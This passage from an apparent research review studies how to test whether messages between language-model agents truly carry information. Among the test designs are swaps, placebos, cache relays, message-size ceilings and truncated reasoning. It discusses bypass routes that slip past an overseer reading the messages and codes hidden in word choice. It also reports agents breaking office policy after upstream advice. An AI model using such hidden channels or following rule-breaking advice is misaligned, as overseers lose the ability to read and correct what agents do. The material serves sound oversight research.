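
Gazzaev and colleagues also gave a smaller model an artificial task in which it had to follow a chain of made-up lookup facts split between two agents. The right message raised its accuracy from 8.6% to 72.9%, while a swapped one brought it back to 9.3%. Accuracy also stayed near chance with messages full of zeros, random numbers with the same average and spread as real messages, or the receiver's own messages. The researchers then replaced a fact on the sender's side, which made a different answer correct, without changing the receiver's context. The receiver changed its answer in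 89.4% of cases and gave the new correct answer in 72.9%. In a second task, the receiver needed a code from a table that only the other agent could see. When the researchers swapped an entry in the table, the receiver gave the replacement code every time.

Changing one fact in a message is a more demanding test than swapping the whole message, because the tester has to predict a particular new action. A receiver that is merely confused by an unexpected message has no reason to choose that action more often than others. The tester can edit a text message directly. When the message is a list of internal states, nobody knows which numbers to edit, so the tester has to take the message from a case that differs only in the fact of interest. Either way, the change should reach the receiver only through the message. If the tester alters the file and reruns the whole system, the change could also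 reach the receiver by another route.

### When the message is advice

Zhu used neutral placebos to test whether messages lead agents to break rules. Two specialists and a coordinator worked on a task first, and Zhu froze their output. An executor in a simulated office then received their real message, a neutral text in the same format, or nothing. The executor chose one of three scripts: check a prerequisite, such as an approval, and then carry out an operation; carry out the operation without checking; or do nothing. A program ran the chosen script in two worlds, one where the prerequisite held and one where it didn't. Breaking the policy in the second world counted as a violation.

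In the first set of tasks, the executor always had a safe script available without outside help. Over 960 matched comparisons with four models, violation rates were 21.4% with the real message, 5.0% with the placebo and 1.0% with the message hidden. The real message raised the rate by 20.3 percentage points compared with hiding it. The placebo also raised it by about four points, and the other 16.4 depended on what the message said.

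The 1.0% is less reassuring than it looks because some of the executor's safety without a message came from doing less. Where the prerequisite held, the executor completed 96.5% of the operations with the real message, 65.9% with the placebo and 55.9% with no message.

In a follow-up with 959 saved messages, Zhu sorted the messages by what they recommended and found that the average combines opposite effects. Of 219 messages that recommended direct execution, 218 led to a violation, compared with 21 when a neutral text replaced them. Of 713 that recommended checking first, none led to a violation, compared with 39 for the neutral text. Zhu sorted the messages after earlier results were known and didn't assign the advice at random, but the executors followed it almost without exception. The study's Claude Sonnet 5 teams never recommended direct execution in this follow-up, and their messages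 had no effect on violations.

In the same follow-up, Zhu withheld the message in two ways. Violations fell from 22.7% to 4.2% when the message was masked and to 1.7% when it arrived only after the executor had chosen. The executor couldn't read the recommendation before choosing in either case, so the violation rate in a "no message" baseline can differ by a few points depending on how the message is withheld.

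In a second set of twelve tasks, the executor needed a lookup route that only the upstream message supplied. The real message raised safe completion from 14.6% to 88.7%, a gain of 74.2 points before rounding. The gain stayed between 72.3 and 76.4 points when any one task was left out. The placebo reached 22.1%, and a message with a wrong route led to safe completion in only one of 240 runs. Zhu built these tasks to depend on the message, so the results don't show how often real systems depend on messages. The tasks serve as a positive control, which checks that the test can detect a known effect before its negative results are trusted.

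### Changing who seems to be speaking

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) varied the apparent sender of messages as well as their text. Pairs of agents played repeated games with two actions, A and B, and in some games each agent sent one sentence before every round. These messages were cheap talk, meaning that sending them didn't affect payoffs or commit an agent to an action. On average, agents switched actions between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% with them.

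A full game doesn't show how this happens, because a message in the first round changes the actions, which then enter both agents' histories and affect every later round. The researchers therefore replayed recorded games. They kept the history before each decision exactly as it had been and replaced only the current message. The receiver got one of the following:

1. The partner's real message.
2. Its own message, presented as the partner's.
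3. The partner's message, presented as its own.
4. Its own message, presented as its own.
5. Unrelated dummy text.
6. The same dummy text, formatted as a message from the partner.
7. No message.

For each version, they read off the model's probability of choosing A in one round, p, and in the next, q. The expected switching rate is the chance that two independent choices differ, p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. If both probabilities are 0.5, this rate is 50%, and if both are 0.9, it is 18%.

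For Qwen 2.5 7B, the partner's real message lowered expected switching by 12.94 points compared with no message. Dummy text lowered it by 7.39 points, but the same dummy text formatted as the partner's raised it by 8.19. With the format held fixed, the real words therefore lowered switching by about 21 points. Measured as a reduction in switching, the presence effect splits into −8.19 points from the formatted dummy text and 21.12 from the real words. A tester who had used unformatted dummy text as the placebo would have estimated the effect of the words at about six points. The apparent source also mattered. Qwen's own text lowered switching by 13.13 points when it seemed to come from the partner, while the partner's text lowered it by only 4.38 when it seemed to be Qwen's own.

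The formatted dummy text increased expected switching in all four models, by 0.52 to 10.92 points. This is direct evidence that a message without relevant content can disturb the receiving agent.

Attribution made less difference in Zhu's office tasks. Changing only the visible sender's name moved the violation rate from 22.7% to 22.2%. Sixty of the 959 actions (6.3%) changed, but identical prompts also sometimes produced different actions, so many of these changes may be due to chance.

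Replaying one decision at a time can miss the influence of earlier messages. In Granite 3.3 8B, messages cut switching by 73.5 points over whole games, but in the replay the current message had almost no effect. Lorè and colleagues suggest that the effect builds up through earlier messages, the accumulated history, or the text the agent itself has written. All of these stay in the receiver's context when the tester swaps only the latest message. For example, swapping the second message will not reveal that an agent learned the colour from the first.

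### A receiver that listens but has other sources

A receiver may follow a swapped message even when it has other information to go on, so neither a large content effect nor a high CIC shows that the message was its only source. For example, a receiver that has opened the file and can see a large red object will still pick a blue box if the message says "blue" and its instructions say to trust the sender about the colour.

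Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* that language models can behave like this without any such instruction. They gave receivers their own evidence, such as retrieved passages or a database description, and first identified the questions each receiver could answer correctly from that evidence alone in at least two of three attempts. When the receivers also saw an upstream agent's message, they got 297 of 2,667 such questions wrong (11.1%). The rate reached 32% for one combination of receiver and benchmark. The researchers inspected 82 of these reversals, and in 77 the receiver had adopted the exact wrong answer in the message.

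They also reversed the conclusions of messages while keeping the format and the citations. Making a correct conclusion wrong lowered accuracy in all eleven combinations they tested, and correcting a wrong one raised it in all eleven. Changing only the final answer line and one sentence stating the conclusion had a significant effect in four of nine. Answering twice doesn't fully explain why the receiver changed its answers. On a database task with GPT-4o mini, 17 correct answers became wrong with the message, compared with 2 when the receiver made the same number of calls without it.

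These receivers passed every test of listening, even though each had a second source for the right answer in its own context. Passing therefore doesn't show that the message was the receiver's only source. The QASC receiver, for example, fell to 46.8% accuracy with swapped messages, but it answered 72.6% of the questions correctly with no message, when guessing would give 12.5%. The second source in these cases was legitimate evidence, but the same problem arises if the sender's private context leaks to the receiver. A receiver that drops its own evidence in favor of a message may also drop what it learned from the sender's notes.

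A swap can still expose a bypass for anything the message leaves out. If the receiver with the open file gets "blue", picks the large blue box, and keeps matching the size in the file over many fresh cases, then the size is reaching it by another route. A bypass for the colour is harder to detect, because the receiver may follow the false message even if it has the true colour from another source. It helps to use a swapped message that offers no rival answer. In Cheng and colleagues' test with made-up names, the wrong message held no pair that could answer the question, so the receiver had no false answer to follow and could have used another source if it had one. Its scores stayed close to chance, which is much better evidence against a bypass than a receiver following a wrong message.

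## Whether the receiver needed the message

When swapping a message leaves the receiver's score unchanged, the receiver may have been able to do the task without the message. The score would then stay the same even if the channel worked well, so this result does not show that the channel carries no information.

Suppose the receiver in the coloured-box example follows its prompt whenever the prompt and message disagree, and the tester picks swapped messages at random. The content effect then depends on whether the prompt also states the colour and whether the message arrives.

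| Content effect | The message arrives | A fault blocks the message |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt also states the colour | 0 points | 0 points |
| Only the message states the colour | 25 points | 0 points |

A receiver needs a message to the extent that it would do worse without the information in it, given everything else it has, including its prompt, its tools and what it learned in training. If it would do just as well, the message is redundant. For example, if the message reports a colour that the prompt already states, the test gives zero whether or not the channel works.

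Messages can also help on some questions and hurt on others, leaving average accuracy unchanged. In *Beyond Final Accuracy*, Li and colleagues count the questions that a receiver gets right only with the message (N_gain) and those it gets right only without it (N_loss). The change in accuracy over N questions is (N_gain − N_loss) / N, which is zero whenever the two counts are equal, however large they are.

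### Creating the need

A fresh secret removes most of the ambiguity from a null result, because the receiver can only guess the secret without the message. If the score is at chance with both the right and the swapped message, the channel failed or the receiver ignored the message. If the score is high with both, the secret reached the receiver by some route other than the message. On an ordinary task, the same high score could mean that the receiver already knew the answer.

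*Share the Symbol, Not the Vector* (2026) makes the receiver need the message in another way. It gives the receiver identical input in two "worlds" where the right answers differ, and counts a success only if the receiver is right in both. Without a message, the receiver cannot tell the worlds apart, so it gives the same answer twice and its joint score is zero. This stricter score is useful because a receiver can get many single answers right by guessing. In one comparison condition, a receiver got 49.0% of single answers right, where chance was 50%, but was right in both worlds only 2.5% of the time.

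### The registry test

Cheng and colleagues did the most thorough study of whether the receiver needed the message. Their test with made-up names was the earlier example of a fresh secret. They audited LatentMAS, a released system whose agents are copies of one model and pass on a key-value cache instead of text. As a language model reads, it computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token at every layer, and stores them in the cache to use when it processes later tokens. LatentMAS puts the sender's cache in front of the receiver's own, so the receiver continues roughly as if it had read what the sender read. The system's developers credit its gains to the "latent thoughts" in the cache.

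Only the sender read a registry that paired four made-up names with signal words. The receiver had to pick the name paired with a given word. Cheng and colleagues varied the contents of the cache that reached the receiver but kept its size and format the same. They ran the same 500 questions three times, and the runs differed only in the receiver's random sampling. The table gives the scores for Qwen3-8B.

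| What the receiver got | Correct out of 500, in each run |
|---|---|
| The sender's cache for this question | 500, 500, 500 |
| A cache from a registry that could not answer the question | 126, 122, 117 |
| A swapped cache, from another question | 53, 60, 53 |
| A cache filled with zeros | 8, 11, 8 |
| The registry as text in the receiver's own prompt | 500, 500, 500 |

The last row checks that the receiver could do the task when it had the facts. Scores can fall well below the 25% expected from guessing because Cheng and colleagues count unreadable answers as wrong. The swapped cache scored lower because the receiver followed it. About 64% of the receiver's answers were the option that would have been correct for the question the cache came from, compared with 21 to 23% when the cache came from the irrelevant registry.

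The result held for four other models. Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B and phi-4 got at least 498 of 500 questions right with the sender's cache. Mistral-Nemo-12B got 420 to 431 right with the cache but at least 499 when it read the registry as text, so its cache relay seems to lose some of the information. With the registry rewritten as short paragraphs of prose, Qwen3-8B again scored 500 in every run with the right cache and at most 33 with any control cache.

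It is less clear which part of the cache carries the facts. The cache holds states from the sender's reading of the registry and from its later "thoughts". When a version of LatentMAS discarded the states from reading and kept only the newest thoughts, the score fell to about 3.5%. This suggests that the receiver got the names from the reading states, but the answers were mostly unreadable, so the low score may have other causes.

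### The same channel on ordinary questions

Cheng and colleagues then repeated the swap on standard benchmarks, where both agents saw the same question and the receiver could often answer it alone. They used GSM8K, ARC-Challenge and MedQA (medical licensing exam questions), with 500 questions and five runs for each combination of model and benchmark. Before looking at the results, they chose an equivalence margin of 2.8 points, because LatentMAS's developers report an average gain of 2.8% over a version that communicates in text.

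| Model and benchmark | Right cache (%) | Swapped cache (%) | Content effect (points) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 90.76 | 89.24 | +1.52 | 1.08 to 1.96 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 88.28 | 88.08 | +0.20 | −1.19 to 1.59 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 93.68 | 93.68 | 0.00 | −0.98 to 0.98 |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 96.60 | 96.96 | −0.36 | −1.08 to 0.36 |
| Qwen3-8B, MedQA | 75.20 | 74.80 | +0.40 | −1.34 to 2.14 |
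| Qwen3-14B, GSM8K | 93.56 | 94.00 | −0.44 | −1.06 to 0.18 |
| Qwen3-14B, ARC-Challenge | 96.40 | 96.44 | −0.04 | −0.66 to 0.58 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, GSM8K | 79.20 | 80.32 | −1.12 | −2.55 to 0.31 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, ARC-Challenge | 13.44 | 14.32 | −0.88 | −2.74 to 0.98 |

All seven Qwen3 results passed the equivalence test. Only Qwen3-4B on GSM8K showed a detectable content effect, which was positive in all five runs. Zhang and Emu, who audited the same system at about the same time, found a larger positive effect there, of 5.17 points. Their estimate comes from 100 problems rather than 500, so chance may explain part of the difference.

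The two Mistral-Nemo intervals also lie inside the margin, but Cheng and colleagues report these results as inconclusive because both narrowly failed the test after correction for multiple testing. The ARC-Challenge result for this model is weak evidence in any case, because so many of the model's answers were unreadable that it scored below chance.

The cache did affect the receiver. When it contained random numbers with the same average and spread as the real ones, Qwen3-8B got at most two questions out of 500 right in each run on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge. The swapped caches could rarely have supplied the correct answer by chance on GSM8K, where only 7 of the 500 came from a question with the same answer. Cheng and colleagues took their GSM8K questions from the benchmark's training set, which the models may have memorised, but the content effect was also close to zero (−0.64 points) on test-set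 questions.

A small average effect doesn't exclude a large effect on a few questions. A cache that raised accuracy by 50 points on one question in twenty would add 2.5 points overall, which is within the margin. The margin is also wide for individual benchmarks. The developers' figures for these seven Qwen3 combinations range from −1.6 to +2.3 points, and they report a gain of 0.3 on MedQA, which is too small to distinguish from zero given the interval in the table.

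MedQA also shows how misleading a comparison with an empty cache can be. Filling the cache with zeros lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 14.7 points, from 75.20% to 60.52%, while swapping it lowered accuracy by 0.4. Cheng and colleagues also ran the receiver with no cache at all, and it scored 64.20%. The 14.7 points therefore consist of three parts:

- 0.4 points from having the cache for the right question.
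- 10.6 points from having any real cache rather than none.
- 3.7 points of damage from the zeros.

Some of the 10.6 points came from formatting. Without a cache, 554 of 2,500 answers were unreadable, compared with 34 of 2,500 with the right cache. Among the readable answers, the receiver was right more often without the cache, about 82% of the time compared with 76%. This gives little support to the idea that useful medical thoughts passed between the agents, though it doesn't prove that the cache made the receiver's reasoning worse, because the unreadable answers may have been to harder questions. On ARC-Challenge, the smaller Qwen3-4B did better without any cache, scoring 95.64% alone and about 88% with either the right cache or a swapped one.

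### One task with and without need

The registry questions and the benchmarks differ in many ways besides whether the receiver needs the message, so Cheng and colleagues also varied need within a single task. They kept the registry questions but also put the true registry in the receiver's prompt. Qwen3-8B then got all 500 questions right in every run, whether it received the right cache, the irrelevant one or a swapped one. Without the registry in the prompt, swapping the cache had lowered its score by 88 to 89 points.

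The model and the channel were the same in both conditions, and the sender's cache still contained the names. The content effect disappeared only because the receiver had a second copy of the facts. Cheng and colleagues say this result supports the role of need but does not establish it, because a score of 100% leaves no room for the right cache to help.

For an overseer, that second copy could equally be a bypass. A test on tasks the receiver can already solve therefore gives little evidence about whether the message is a binding bottleneck. It doesn't show whether the receiver would use the message when it had to, and it wouldn't reveal a bypass, because the leaked information wouldn't raise the score.

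### Need without delivery

A receiver can need a message badly and still get nothing from it. Cheng and colleagues ran the registry test on two other released systems, with Qwen3-8B as the receiver in both. KVComm relays only some layers of the cache, here 11 of 36. C2C uses a trained component, called a projector, to translate one model's cache for a different model, and here the sender was Qwen2.5-7B.

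| Correct out of 500, in each run | LatentMAS | KVComm | C2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right cache | 500, 500, 500 | 165, 153, 156 | 114, 114, 117 |
| Swapped cache | 53, 60, 53 | 111, 117, 111 | 104, 111, 126 |
| Cache from an irrelevant registry | 126, 122, 117 | 127, 124, 106 | 99, 108, 113 |
| Zeros | 8, 11, 8 | 126, 119, 119 | 29, 26, 35 |

The receiver needed the names equally in all three systems, and got at least 498 of 500 right when it could read them as text. With KVComm, the right cache helped in every run, but its advantage over a swapped one was only 7 to 11 points, about a tenth of the advantage in LatentMAS. The researchers had chosen which layers to relay using the same kind of task, which should have favoured KVComm.

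With C2C, the advantage was 2.0, 0.6 and −1.8 points, so the test detected no transfer of the sender's facts. The right cache still scored about 17 points higher than a cache of zeros, and a tester who compared only those two would have concluded that the channel worked. The C2C result applies to one released pair of models, which C2C's developers barely evaluated. Cheng and colleagues do not claim that C2C's published gains are spurious.

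*Draft-KV* (Wu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested C2C with a smaller pair of models on ordinary benchmarks, where it does produce gains. Communication raised the receiver's accuracy by 12.29 points on MMLU-Redux, a general knowledge test, 13.40 on the science questions of OpenBookQA, and 15.44 on ARC-Challenge. Replacing each message with one from an unrelated question changed accuracy by less than half a point on all three. The gains therefore seem to come from the trained projector improving the receiver, whichever message arrives. When the researchers trained their own versions of C2C, 13 of 20 intervals for the effect of message content included zero, and the other seven effects were small.

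A benchmark gain after adding communication is therefore not evidence that content was transmitted. Another sign of trouble, Wu and colleagues point out, is that a better sender hardly helped. Across a range of C2C senders, the sender's own accuracy on MMLU-Redux rose by 29.85 points, while the whole system's accuracy rose by 3.54.

Wu and colleagues' own channel behaves very differently. The sender drafts an answer, and the receiver gets the sender's internal states from that drafting. With Qwen3-8B as the sender, a receiver with only half a billion parameters scored 78.04% on MMLU-Redux, compared with 37.45% alone and 36.40% with swapped messages. Swapped messages did almost no harm, partly because the channel had been trained to limit it. Nearly all of the content effect of about 42 points is therefore a gain from the right message. Both agents saw the same question, so a receiver can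 need the message on an ordinary benchmark, even if neither agent has private facts, when the sender knows much more.

### Finding the questions where the message is redundant

Need also varies from one question to the next. In *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?*, Li and colleagues looked for questions on which a receiver could skip another agent's message. Their aim was to save time, but the method amounts to a test for redundancy:

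1. Before any message arrives, the receiver reads the question, and a program records the probability it gives to its favourite option. Its uncertainty is one minus that probability.
2. If the uncertainty is at or below a threshold, the system skips the message and the receiver answers alone.
3. To choose the threshold, the researchers try 20 candidates on a set of calibration questions. Among the n questions that a candidate would skip, they count the k answers that differ from the answers given with the message.
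4. A candidate passes if a true rate of 5% changed answers would produce k or fewer changes with a probability of at most 0.001. The system uses the largest threshold that passes, and always waits for the message if none does.

Even if no answer changes, a candidate has to skip at least 135 questions to pass, because 0.95¹³⁵ is just under 0.001. The procedure can be run without knowing the correct answers, since it only compares the receiver's answers with and without the message.

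In the main study, 8 of 18 combinations of model pair, benchmark and message type passed. With the largest pair (Qwen2.5-7B as the helper and Qwen3-8B as the receiver), both text and C2C messages could be skipped on some questions in all three benchmarks. With the smallest pair, messages changed about half of the answers on the two science benchmarks, and no threshold passed.

Many messages were redundant even where messaging improved accuracy. In four such cases, the system skipped 59 to 80% of text messages on new questions and kept an estimated 76 to 95% of the accuracy gain. With a Llama receiver on ARC-Challenge, for example, skipping 68% of the messages changed 15 of 794 answers and kept 3.24 points of the 3.41-point gain. A three-agent system skipped its verifier agent on 39.9% of 2,000 questions and kept 12.55 points of a 12.80-point gain.

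The message matters on only a minority of a benchmark's questions, so averaging over all of them dilutes any effect of its content. The effect should be easier to detect on questions where the receiver is unsure. But confidence doesn't always show whether the receiver needs the message, because a receiver can be confidently wrong, and the probe can't predict which messages would correct it. The probe hardly worked on GSM8K, because the receiver has already worked out the answer by the time it states its final number, and so shows no doubt.

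A message that rarely changes the answer isn't necessarily good. The receiver was less accurate with every C2C channel that passed than it was alone. With the largest pair on OpenBookQA, it got 598 of 742 questions right with the messages and 617 without them.

### From made-up names to ordinary work

Registries of random names guarantee that the receiver needs the message, but using them is unlike most of what agents do in practice. The receiver only has to look up one explicit fact, and it has no competing source or prior belief. A channel that passes this test can carry a name, but it may still fail to carry a judgment about which clause of a contract matters or the reasons for rejecting a plan. The prose version is only slightly closer to real text, because it consists of four sentences with fixed wording. Cheng and colleagues make no claims about documents written by people.

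A perfect score also doesn't show how much the receiver relies on messages in ordinary work. LatentMAS delivered every name but contributed almost nothing specific to the question on most of the benchmarks. Conversely, C2C's failure with random strings might partly reflect unfamiliar material, since its developers trained the projector on natural language. C2C also showed no detectable transfer in the prose test, which makes this explanation less likely.

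These results also concern caches, whereas an overseer who wants to read the messages cares about text. The condition with the registry in the prompt doesn't test text messages, because no sender wrote that text. A sender that summarises a long document in words has to choose which facts to include, but it doesn't have to choose if it passes on a cache of everything it read.

A tester can make the test more like ordinary work by adding details the receiver can't already know to realistic material. In the contract example, a program could choose the payment amount and due date at random, insert them into a real contract, and give that contract only to the summarising agent. The receiver then needs the summary to fill in those two fields of the payment form. It may still fill in the other fields from what it knows about contracts, so the test doesn't show that it needed the summary for those.

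## Shrinking the message step by step

Swapping a message removes all of its correct information at once. A tester can also remove it gradually, by having the sender say less and less about a fresh secret and recording the receiver's score at each message size. The reasoning is the same as in a dose-response study, where an effect that stays the same at every dose, down to zero, probably doesn't come from the drug. If the message is the receiver's only source of information about the secret, a small enough message must lower its score. The tester can calculate the highest possible score at each size before running the test.

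### A ceiling on the receiver's score

Suppose the secret is one of 16 equally likely values and the sender can send one of N different messages. A receiver that always responds to the same message in the same way can give at most N different answers, and it is right only when the secret is one of them. The chance of that is at most N times the probability of the likeliest value, p_max:

P(right) ≤ min(1, N × p_max)

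A receiver that answers partly at random can't beat this limit, because it is in effect picking at random among fixed rules, none of which can beat it.

| Message size | Possible messages | Highest expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 1 | 1/16 (6.25%) |
| 1 bit | 2 | 1/8 (12.5%) |
| 2 bits | 4 | 1/4 (25%) |
| 3 bits | 8 | 1/2 (50%) |
| 4 bits | 16 | 1 (100%) |

The ceiling holds whatever the messages mean. The agents may have agreed on a clever code beforehand, and it still applies.

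A score reliably above the ceiling therefore proves that the receiver has another source of information. With two possible messages, a receiver averages at most 25 right answers in 200 runs, and one that performs exactly at the ceiling gets 40 or more only about 0.2% of the time. Before concluding that there is a bypass, the tester should check the count of messages, because if the sender can also stay silent, silence is a third message and the ceiling is 3/16.

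Small messages are best for exposing a bypass. Suppose the bypass delivers the secret in 10% of runs and the receiver performs at the ceiling in the rest. With one possible message, the expected score rises from 6.25% to 15.6%. With eight, it rises only from 50% to 55%, and with sixteen it can't rise because it is already 100%.

A score below the ceiling is harder to interpret, because the agents may have no good way to encode the values in the messages they are allowed. The tester can give both agents a codebook, for example one in which each of four messages stands for a group of four values. A receiver that understands the codebook and has no other source should score 25%. If it scores 10%, it is failing to use information it has, and it might fail to use leaked information too.

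Drawing the secret uniformly also helps. If one value has a probability of 1/4 and the other fifteen have 1/20 each, the formula gives a limit of 50% with two possible messages, but a receiver that relies only on the message can't exceed 30%, the sum of the two largest probabilities. A receiver that bypasses the message could therefore score above 30% without exceeding the formula's limit.

### Four ways to limit a message

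Cutting a message to a few tokens only weakly limits the information it can carry. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different ten-token messages, which is about 166 bits (10 × log₂ 100,000). Ordinary English uses a small fraction of the possible sequences, but the tester has to count every message the sender could send when calculating the ceiling. A single token can carry 16.6 bits, and naming one of 16 values takes only four, so the ceiling for this secret stays at 100% until the tester removes the last token.

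A tight test restricts agents to a fixed list of messages, with a program replacing anything else with a default from the list. The tester also has to count the possible combinations of messages over a whole exchange, since two messages from a list of four allow 16. In *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) trained agents for a simulated search-and-rescue task to send one of 16 codes, or 4 bits, at a time. An episode used about 800 bits, or roughly 200 messages, which is far too many to set a useful limit on the information sent. The count also leaves out any information the agents can convey by choosing when to send.

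Noise is a third method. With probability e, a program replaces the sender's message with one picked at random from the list. For the 16-valued secret and up to 16 messages, the ceiling becomes

(1 − e) × N/16 + e × 1/16

With sixteen messages and e = 0.5, it is 53.1%. The tester can lower it in steps as small as they like without changing the message's length or format. However, the sender must not be able to repeat a message, because a receiver can often reconstruct it from several noisy copies.

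Another model can also paraphrase the message, which may destroy a code hidden in the choice of words but keeps whatever the message openly says. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had a language model paraphrase another model's written reasoning without seeing the question. Accuracy barely changed on almost all tasks, so the exact wording probably wasn't carrying hidden information that affected the answers. But paraphrasing sets no numerical limit on how much information gets through, since a paraphrase can state the whole secret.

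### Rate and distortion

Rate-distortion theory studies the same trade-off in general. The rate is how much information a summary Z carries about its source X, and the distortion is the average error of whatever someone reconstructs from the summary. The rate-distortion function gives the lowest rate at which any method of summarising can keep the average error at or below D:

R(D) = min I(X; Z), over all methods with average error ≤ D

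Limiting mutual information is a looser restriction than limiting the number of messages. Suppose the secret is one of 16 values, and the sender names the right one 49% of the time and otherwise names one of the other fifteen at random. The message carries only 1 bit about the secret, yet a receiver that guesses the named value is right 49% of the time. A closed set of two messages also carries at most 1 bit, but it lets the receiver be right at most 12.5% of the time. A tester who knows only that a message carries 1 bit on average therefore can't use the 12.5% ceiling.

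He, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, applied the theory to pairs of language models. A "compressor", usually a small model, reads a long document and a question and summarises what is relevant, with instructions not to answer. A "predictor", usually a larger model, answers from the summary. To estimate how much information the summary carries about the document, the researchers do the following:

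1. Take n documents and have the compressor write several summaries of each.
2. Compute the probability that a language model would write each summary, given its own document.
3. Average the probability of the same summary over all n documents.
4. Divide the first probability by the average, take the logarithm, and average the results over all summaries.

If a summary is equally probable for every document, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero. The ratio reaches its maximum, n, when the summary is probable only for its own document, so the estimate can't exceed log n. With the 20 documents used for each question-answering benchmark, the limit is 4.3 bits, just enough to identify the document. A summary that gave little besides the patient's name could therefore come close to the limit, even if it omitted everything the predictor needed.

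On LongHealth, a benchmark about the records of 20 fictional patients, the largest Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 compressors reached this maximum. He and colleagues report that accuracy was 1.6 times as high with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 compressor as with a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The larger model's summaries were 4.6 times shorter and carried 5.5 times as much information per token. The estimated information per summary rose by only about a fifth, so most of the gain per token came from shorter text. Enlarging the predictor from 70 to 405 billion parameters raised accuracy by at most 12%. In a system that writes research reports, compressors with as few as 3 billion parameters retained 99% of the quality of a leading model at 26% of the cost.

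He et al. plot distortion (one minus accuracy) against bits per token and fit a curve that falls exponentially towards a floor. On web pages, the estimated information also correlated with how well a model predicted the correct answer (r = −0.84 with perplexity, which is lower when the model gives that answer a higher probability). The rate changed when they switched to a better compressor, which also makes fewer mistakes, so their curves are not sweeps of capacity alone. In 36.3% of the compressor errors they examined, the summary contained a wrong answer, which a higher length limit alone would not have corrected.

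### Cutting written reasoning short

The first truncation experiments on language models shortened the reasoning that a single model writes before it answers. Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They cut the reasoning after each sentence, asked the model for an answer, and recorded how often it matched the answer given after the full reasoning. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems of AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

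Reasoning can change a model's answers often without making them much more accurate. On the logic questions of LogiQA, cutting the text changed answers more often than on any other benchmark except AQuA, yet the full reasoning raised accuracy by only one point. The experiments also suggest that models rely less on written reasoning as they improve. On seven of the eight benchmarks, the model with 175 billion parameters was less likely to change its answer after reasoning than a version with 13 billion.

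Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models, which write far longer reasoning. After each sentence, they inserted the marker that ends the reasoning and made the model answer immediately. Averaged over all tasks, Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32% of queries and wrote another 760 tokens after the last change. When the task was to choose a tool, the answer almost never changed.

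The forced answers were also unstable. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, the model briefly switched to another answer and back about three times per text. Datta and colleagues therefore counted a change only if it lasted for several sentences. Shrinking messages step by step requires a similar precaution, or a chance switch will look like the point at which a fact disappeared.

Other evidence suggests that early decisions are rarer. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested models mostly on mathematics problems and found that they settled on an answer early in fewer than 5% of cases. The two results come from different tasks and methods of measurement, so the share of reasoning that matters in one setting probably doesn't apply to another.

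In all these experiments, the model could still see the question, so none of them tests whether the text was the only route to the answer.

### What the curve can look like

Without a ceiling, a tester has only the shape of the curve to go on, and each shape has more than one explanation.

| As the message shrinks, the score | Explanation that concerns content | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|
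| Falls gradually | The receiver loses facts it was using | The receiver has less text to work with, whatever it says |
| Stays flat | The shortest message still contains everything needed | The receiver has the facts elsewhere, or ignores the message |
| Drops suddenly | The cut removed one crucial fact | The cut broke the format |
| Rises | The removed text was wrong | Long messages distract the receiver |

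If the score for a fresh secret falls gradually as the message shrinks and the format stays fixed, that is good evidence that the receiver uses the message. A bypass could still work some of the time, and only comparing the height of the curve with the ceiling would reveal it. For some tasks, theory also predicts how much communication the agents need. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues) derives bounds for tasks such as recalling a fact or following a chain of facts, and reports that experiments with language models show the predicted trade-offs.

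In a study by He and colleagues, compressors were told to write three, six or nine sentences, and neither accuracy nor the estimated information changed much. Redundancy in the receiver could produce the same result, but more likely three sentences were enough to hold the relevant facts. The tighter limit shortened the messages without reducing their information, so it didn't really test what happens when the receiver gets less of it.

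A sudden drop may depend on where a message states its conclusion. Garcia gave models questions with worked solutions and put errors in the last third of each solution. On 300 school mathematics problems, this lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 points when the solutions ended with a line stating the answer. When Garcia removed only that line before adding the errors, accuracy fell by only 4 points. A tester who cuts such messages from the end would delete the answer line first and could easily mistake the resulting drop for the loss of a crucial reasoning step.

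Garcia also wrote solutions with correct reasoning and a wrong final line. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong line in 63 to 100% of cases, while a 32-billion-parameter model did so in about 1%. Cliffs of this kind may therefore be less common with large models. Garcia recommends first checking how well the model does with the question alone, then trying every position in the text.

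Broken outputs can also look like an improvement. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) asked a model how to get to a car wash, where the tempting mistake is to walk and leave the car behind. It at first reported fewer wrong answers when the model reasoned at length, with rates of 45 to 95% across conditions. But 35 outputs contained no answer, and in 31 of them a limit of 1,024 tokens had cut the model off mid-reasoning. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, wrong answers returned to 85 to 100%. This is a reason to count missing answers separately from right and wrong ones.

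Scores sometimes rise as text shrinks. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) kept only the first 75%, 50% or 25% of a model's reasoning, then asked for the answer. More of the originally wrong answers became right as the text got shorter. This is weaker evidence that the extra text distracted the model than it looks, because answers that start out wrong can only stay wrong or improve. When only a quarter of the reasoning remained, more than half of the originally right answers became wrong.

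The LongHealth results are better evidence. GPT-4o scored about 4 points higher when it read summaries from the best small compressors than when it read the patients' records. The long records may have distracted it, but the compressors had also done part of its task by finding the relevant passages.

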